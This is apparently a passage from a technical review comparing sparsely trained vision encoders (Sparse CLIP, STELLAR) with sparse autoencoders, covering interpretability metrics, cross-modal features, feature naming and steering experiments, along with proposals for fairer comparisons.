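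Sparse CLIP may encode mostly the main subject of a picture, and TAPAScore could test this. If Sparse CLIP ignores an umbrella at the edge of a street scene, its umbrella features are already inactive and cannot switch off when an edit removes the umbrella. Its score would then be low for small objects in the background but high for main subjects. A dense CLIP with an SAE would need the same test, since its SAE may also lose small objects.

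Participants could do the click and description tasks with Sparse CLIP's coordinates directly. A low score would then be evidence about the encoder itself, since no SAE could be responsible for it. Testing Sparse CLIP alongside an SAE on dense CLIP, with the same images and feature selection method, would show which has features that people understand better.

The coordinates of STELLAR's concept tokens are dense, so it is unclear what "active" would mean for them. Researchers could instead count a prototype as active when an image has a token assigned to it, and then calculate MATCHScore and TAPAScore for prototypes. They could also compare the patches where a token has a high weight with labelled regions, as in Network Dissection, or ask people to click where they expect that token to apply. If an umbrella is edited out of an image, STELLAR will still produce the same number of tokens,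 but none should be assigned to the prototype for umbrellas.

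## Sparsely trained encoders and sparse autoencoders compared

The choice between a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a sparsely trained encoder depends first on whether the encoder already exists. Suppose a shop sorts product photos with CLIP and finds that an apple with the word "pear" written on it was sorted with the pears. To find out why, the shop has to study the model it uses, and an SAE trained on that model's activations can help. Training Sparse CLIP would produce a different model, which might make the same mistake for another reason or not make it at all. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that insights from their sparse models don't transfer directly to existing dense ones.

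Someone choosing an encoder for a new system can consider both approaches. Adding a sparse layer to a finished model, as Wen and colleagues did, takes far less compute than training an encoder on billions of image-text pairs. They also argue that large models have proven difficult to train from scratch under sparsity constraints. Sparse CLIP's accuracy is close to that of its dense baseline, which is evidence that this difficulty isn't general.

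A sparsely trained encoder usually makes only its output sparse. The layers inside Sparse CLIP are as dense as those of any ViT, so its features can show that it detected a dog but not how it did so. Researchers could study the inner layers by training SAEs on them, as Joseph and colleagues did for ordinary CLIP.

### Sparse CLIP and two public autoencoders

Qin and colleagues compared Sparse CLIP with two publicly available SAEs, one from the Prisma toolkit and one that Gytis Daujotas trained for Kandinsky's image encoder. Clarity is the average similarity among the images that activate a feature. The first row gives the average similarity between any two images in the dataset.

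| Model | Clarity, ImageNet | Active features | L0 | Clarity, MetaCLIP | Active features | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two images | 0.485 | – | – | 0.422 | – | – |
| Prisma SAE | 0.519 | 45.1% | 916.0 | 0.509 | 54.8% | 1,007.9 |
| Daujotas's SAE | 0.521 | 41.0% | over 10,000 | 0.450 | 40.5% | over 10,000 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 88.3% | 468.5 | 0.542 | 89.1% | 385.5 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 85.5% | 344.3 | 0.557 | 87.7% | 281.2 |

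Both versions of Sparse CLIP did better than both SAEs on every measure. Clarity scores start from a high baseline, so the differences between them look small. On ImageNet, the sparser version scores 0.074 above the baseline, about twice the margin of the Prisma SAE (0.034) and Daujotas's SAE (0.036). On the MetaCLIP images, the margins are 0.135, 0.087 and 0.028, in the same order.

In the same study, Qin and colleagues tested the Prisma SAE's reconstructions instead of its sparse codes, because this SAE covers only the image encoder. Replacing CLIP's activations with the reconstructions lowered average zero-shot accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6% on six general tests and from 71.1% to 69.5% on six fine-grained ones. The largest drop was on flowers, from 73.3% to 69.5%, and the smallest on pets, from 89.6% to 89.1%.

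This loss affects the model's predictions only if the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Someone who wants to explain a prediction can leave the model as it is and read the SAE's code alongside it. The lost accuracy then indicates how much the explanation misses. The loss also varies between SAEs and tasks. In experiments by Olson and colleagues, a linear classifier on SAE codes was about two points more accurate on ImageNet than one on CLIP's original vectors, but less accurate on some other datasets.

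### Other differences between the models

In the comparison, one sparsely trained encoder scored better than two SAEs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for sparsity, because the models also differ in several other ways.

The Prisma SAE was trained on a ViT-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches. Sparse CLIP uses the larger ViT-L/14, which divides an image of the same size into 256. The dense ViT-B/32 reaches 68.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and the dense ViT-L/14 baseline reaches 78.0%. A stronger encoder may separate concepts better, which could help an SAE trained on it as much as it helps Sparse CLIP.

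The training data also differ, since the Prisma SAE was trained only on ImageNet. That should give the SAE an advantage on ImageNet, but Sparse CLIP leads there too, which weakens this objection to the comparison.

The choice of SAE may matter more. Joseph and colleagues list three SAEs that encode the CLS token in the last layer of this CLIP model. CLIP's loss with the original activations is 6.762.

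| Prisma SAE for layer 11 | L0 on the CLS token | Variance explained | Latents that activate | CLIP's loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trained on all tokens | 1,189 | 98.4% (all tokens) | 99.99% | 6.765 |
| ReLU, trained on CLS tokens | 386 | 65% | over 99.99% | 6.785 |
| TopK with K = 64, trained on CLS tokens | 64 | 84% | 98% | 6.758 |

None of these L0 values matches the 916 in the comparison. Qin and colleagues report that 2.8% of latents were active in the accuracy test. The first SAE in the table has a similar average over all tokens, 1,405 of 49,152 latents (2.9%), so they probably used that one. If so, many of its latents may represent things in patches and rarely respond to the CLS token. That could explain why only 45.1% were active in the comparison, although nearly all activate on some token. In that case, the low share doesn't mean the other latents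 are useless.

The TopK SAE in the last row keeps only 64 latents active and slightly lowers CLIP's loss. It would have been a stronger competitor for someone who wants short, readable codes. Sparsity alone can raise these scores. The sparser version of Sparse CLIP has a higher Clarity than the main one, and Mateusz Pach and colleagues found that similar images activate a latent more often when an SAE allows fewer active latents. Comparing an L0 of 344 with an L0 of 916 therefore partly measures the effect of sparsity, however each model achieved it.

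The fixed threshold of 0.001 may also affect the models differently, because their activations can differ in scale. In a vector of length 1 with 344 equal entries, each entry is about 0.054, and the threshold is about 2% of that. If an SAE's typical activation were 1, the threshold would be 0.1% of it, and many more weak activations would count as active. Setting the threshold as a fraction of each feature's maximum activation would avoid this problem.

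The scores come from the original CLIP, which was trained on captions, and captions rarely mention motion blur or camera angle. An SAE latent for either one could therefore score badly even if it is easy to understand. Scores from a model trained without captions, such as DINOv2, would be fairer to these latents.

Finally, the SAE encodes activations taken before CLIP's final projection into the space shared with text, while Sparse CLIP's features come after that projection. The SAE therefore has to reconstruct information that the projection might discard.

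Wen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing sparse codes that came from the same frozen encoder and had the same number of active entries. An SAE with a contrastive loss retrieved images and captions better than an ordinary SAE, especially with few active entries. However, both methods are post-hoc, and retrieval accuracy doesn't show whether people can interpret the codes. The experiment suggests that some of the benefit of contrastive training may be available without training a new encoder.

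Qin and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison by training SAEs on the final image vectors of their dense ViT-L/14 baseline, using MetaCLIP images, 55,296 latents and several values of K around 344. This would match the network size, type of training data, position in the network, width and sparsity. If Sparse CLIP still scored clearly higher with more than one judge, the advantage would be much easier to attribute to sparse training.

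### Features that respond to both images and text

CLIP places images and text in one space, so one might expect an SAE trained on both to find a single latent for dogs in pictures and dogs in captions. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that this seldom happens. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO, using CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, another model that learns from images and text. For each latent, they computed a modality score:

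modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)

A latent with an average activation of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts has a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means only images activate the latent, and a score of 0 means only texts do. In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1.

Rare latents can't explain this result, because the split became even clearer when the researchers gave more weight to latents with higher average activation. In their SAE on SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and these were far more stable across seeds than the dictionary as a whole. The result also didn't depend on an even mix of training data. The researchers varied the ratio of images to texts from 5:1 to 1:5 and found similar groups of strong image latents and strong text latents each time.

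The embeddings are part of the cause. In CLIP and SigLIP, two images are on average more similar to each other than an image is to a text, so images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. But when Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to classify embeddings as images or texts, a substantial number of the directions did little better than guessing.

Such a direction can still belong to a latent that only images activate. Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two coordinates. The first measures how strongly the input is about dogs and varies evenly between −1 and 1. The second is 1 for images and −1 for captions. An SAE has two dog latents, with the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1).

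| Input | First dog latent | Second dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog (0.8, 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Caption about a dog (0.8, −1) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the limit on active latents allows only one of the two latents to be active, images always activate the first and captions the second, so their modality scores are 1 and 0. Yet their directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and using either direction to separate images from captions would give only 55% accuracy. The selection step causes the split by turning a small difference into an all-or-nothing one.

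Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore look for pairs of latents that connect the two kinds of input. For an image latent i and a text latent j, the bridge score is

Bᵢⱼ = average of (activation of i on an image × activation of j on its caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the atoms. If the dog picture and its caption were the only pair, the two dog latents would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.79. In the real SAEs, one image latent often connects to several text latents. A latent for surfboards, for example, connects to a group of latents for related descriptions.

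Qin and colleagues applied the modality score to the sparser version of Sparse CLIP and found that most of its features respond to both images and text. Most already did so after 1% of training.

The training loss helps explain the difference. With non-negative codes, an image and its caption have a positive inner product only if they share an active feature. Suppose an image has the code (1, 1, 0) and its caption has (1, 0, 1). They share only the first feature, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Without the other two features, it would be 1. The loss therefore directly favors shared features over separate image and text features, although a feature may still be useful if it helps distinguish an image from wrong captions. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct each embedding, so its loss does not favor shared features in this way.

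Qin and colleagues somewhat overstate the SAE result when they describe it as a loss of CLIP's multimodal capabilities. The embeddings still match images with texts, and the bridge scores show that the dictionary retains much of the connection. But reading the SAE codes requires finding pairs or groups of latents, whereas a single Sparse CLIP feature may be enough. A useful comparison for Sparse CLIP would be an SAE with an added loss that encourages matching images and captions to share latents.

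### Naming features with words

A feature with a modality score near 0.5 could still respond to different concepts in images and text, such as dogs in images and taxes in text. Qin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the words and images that activate each feature most.

Qin and colleagues built a vocabulary of 98,619 words by taking the first word from each group of synonyms in WordNet and adding the 20,000 most common English words. They ran every word through Sparse CLIP's text encoder and listed the words that activated each feature most strongly. They then compared these lists with the images that activated each feature most strongly, drawn from a random sample of 80,000. They report that the words fit the images well for most features, but give no figure for the agreement.

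The method needs no captioning model or human labels. A feature whose top words are "dog" and similar terms can be called "dog". The images that activated this feature most strongly included photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text. The feature therefore covers the concept broadly, but it may not distinguish a dog from the word "dog" on a sign.

Labels can go wrong for other features. For one feature, the top words were mostly names of cities, while the images showed British money, buildings and food. "British" is a reasonable summary, but it isn't what the word list gives. Another feature responded most strongly to the word "conjunctivitis", but some of the images that activated it most strongly showed eye makeup. A doctor who relied on the label could misread those images. A single word also can't name a feature for a combination, such as two women or a surfboard on a wave.

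CLIP's text embeddings can also be used to name SAE latents, as Sukrut Rao and colleagues did. This is more direct when the SAE encodes CLIP's final output, which shares a space with text, than when it encodes an inner layer. Sparse CLIP's remaining advantage is that a word activates the same features as an image, so someone can look up a concept by typing its name. This makes it easier to change what a model does.

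### Steering CLIP with SAE latents

Steering means changing a feature to influence a model's output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures how precisely SAE latents can steer CLIP ViT-B/32. The researchers set one latent to a fixed strength in all patches of an image, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how its probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary changed.

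Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in these probabilities. A latent that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n words scores about 1/n. The researchers called a latent steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11%) passed this limit, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. A "dragon" latent did this, for example, while an "apache" latent spread the probability over several words related to helicopters. Many latents had little effect or changed the probabilities of hundreds of words. The researchers used a strength of 150 because higher values made no further difference. Effects may be much weaker at the strengths that occur in ordinary images.

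They also steered the model's original neurons. A similar share of these were steerable, but the SAE has 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of each, the latents could reach about 550 words and the neurons about 50. The sample included only 192 of the 768 neurons, so they averaged about 0.26 words each, compared with 0.05 for the latents. The SAE offers more choices, but this result doesn't show that each latent is a better control. Steering along 12,000 random directions would help show how much of the gain comes from the number of directions.

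Suppressing unwanted information is a more practical test. The researchers compared average activations on images with and without an attribute, then set the latents with the largest differences to zero. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they suppressed latents associated with blond hair while CLIP classified people as male or female. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and overall accuracy improved slightly. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against misleading backgrounds of land or water, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

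These figures come from the best layer for each task. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA improved at all twelve layers, which makes a chance result less likely, but the gain may involve few images. The reported accuracies for this group are all multiples of 1/180. If the group has 180 images, the best result is six more images classified correctly. The worst groups improved further, to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, when the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points.

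They also tested typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. They suppressed 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, that responded more strongly to images with added text. The table compares the method's accuracy on three sets of attacked images with that of Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the text input.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
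|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressing SAE latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing latents helped on all three sets, but by itself it beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point. Combining the two methods gave the best result on the third set. Suppressing the latents also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, but this is a limited check because most ImageNet classes can be recognised without reading. A model that has to read road signs or product labels might suffer more from losing these latents.

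SAE steering can also raise accuracy, so using an SAE inside a model doesn't always cause a loss like the one Qin and colleagues measured for the Prisma SAE. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that modifies CLIP's CLS token through a TopK SAE, without using class labels. On a ViT-L/14, with 128 active latents and a separate SAE for each dataset, the method improved accuracy on all three datasets tested. The gains were smaller than on the ViT-B/16, which started from lower accuracy.

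### Steering a language model through Sparse CLIP

Qin and colleagues also steered Llama, the language model they had connected to the sparser version of Sparse CLIP. They changed Sparse CLIP's features before these reached the adapter between the two models. To replace a dog with a cat in Llama's description, for example, they looked up the features that each word activated most strongly, set the dog features to zero and raised the cat features. In another example, they suppressed the features for "password".

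They tested this on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, they suppressed the strongest features for the correct label, boosted the strongest features for another label chosen at random, and asked the model for the image's main subject. A separate language model then measured how similar the answer was to each label. Answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one, and changing more features at greater strength increased the effect.

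Stronger steering also broke the language model's output more often. Qin and colleagues detected this by looking for abnormally long answers, which became much more common when they boosted many features at high strength. As a compromise, they changed one or two features at a strength of 2.0. The check would miss a short, fluent answer that correctly names the new object but gets everything else in the picture wrong. Suppressing a "password" feature in one example also does not rule out that the model could reveal the information through other features.

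These results can't be ranked against the SAE results, because one study changed CLIP's classifications and the other changed a language model's answers. Finding the right features required sets of images with and without the attribute in the SAE study, but only a word in Sparse CLIP. Using example images may work better for a concept that is hard to name but easy to show, such as a particular kind of image distortion.

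Researchers could compare the two methods directly by adding an SAE to the dense encoder that Qin and colleagues also connected to Llama, identifying latents for the same ImageNet labels, and suppressing and boosting them in the same way. They should measure how much of the remaining description stays correct when both methods change the main subject equally often. They should also report results with and without the SAE's reconstruction error, which may still contain information about the suppressed object.

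### A fair test of STELLAR and autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues compared STELLAR with encoders such as DINO and MAE, so their results can't show whether STELLAR's concepts are easier to interpret or locate in an image than SAE latents. Testing this would require using the same type of network and the same data for both methods, and comparing units that play similar roles.

The best match for an SAE's latents is STELLAR's set of 16,384 prototypes, because all images share them. An SAE with 16,384 latents would give researchers equally many candidates. Each latent already has a map of where it is active. For prototype k, researchers could build a similar map by combining the localisation matrix L with the prototype assignments q:

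mₖ(i) = Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ qⱼₖ

Suppose patch i has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two concept tokens, and these tokens have assignments of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, to a "dog" prototype. The map's value at that patch is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

All the encoders could be ViT-B models trained on ImageNet, since Zhao and colleagues trained STELLAR on it, starting from an MAE. Comparisons with SAEs on three sets of patch tokens would separate the possible causes of a difference.

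| SAE trained on | Difference from STELLAR's prototypes |
|---|---|
| STELLAR's own patch tokens U | method of extracting concepts, with the same network |
| Patch tokens of the original MAE | method of extracting concepts and STELLAR's additional training |
| Patch tokens of DINO | method of extracting concepts and a different training objective |

Sparsity also needs to be matched. If researchers assign each concept token to its best prototype, an image has at most 16 active prototypes, while a patch-level SAE may activate hundreds of latents across the same image. To compare how useful equally short descriptions are, researchers could keep only the 16 SAE latents with the largest total activation in each image. A second comparison could leave both methods at their usual settings to measure what each offers in practice.

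Researchers could use datasets with object masks, such as COCO and ADE20K, to test whether the maps match things people recognise. For each object category, they could choose the best prototype or latent on half of the images and measure its overlap with the masks on the other half. This split matters because, with 16,384 candidates, some will match a category by chance. Both methods should use the same 14 × 14 grid, so that neither benefits from finer maps. Researchers should also report results for small objects separately, since 16 tokens may be too few to give a distant sign its own concept.

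Researchers could also calculate MATCHScore and TAPAScore for both methods, and use TAPAScore's edited images for a more detailed check. If an edit removes an umbrella, the umbrella's map should change where the umbrella was, and the maps for the people beside it should stay almost the same.

Shifting an image crop would test STELLAR's main claim. If researchers move the crop by 32 pixels, or two patches, the prototypes for objects still visible should remain active and their maps should move by the same distance. An SAE might pass this test too, because it applies the same dictionary at every position. If it does, features can keep their meaning as objects move without a separate matrix for location.

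The test also needs simple baselines. For STELLAR, researchers could replace the learned prototypes with random vectors or with k-means clusters of concept tokens. For the SAE, they could use random weights with the same number of active latents. Another baseline could be a map that always marks the centre of the image, since photographers often place the main object there. Running every method with several seeds would show whether the differences between methods are larger than the variation between runs.

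If STELLAR's prototypes did better than an SAE on STELLAR's patch tokens, the factorisation would provide concepts that the SAE misses. If the two did equally well and both beat an SAE on the original MAE, the improvement would come from STELLAR's training, and the factorised format would contribute little to readability. If an SAE on MAE or DINO did as well as STELLAR, people who want localised concepts could keep their existing encoder, although STELLAR would still describe each image with fewer vectors.
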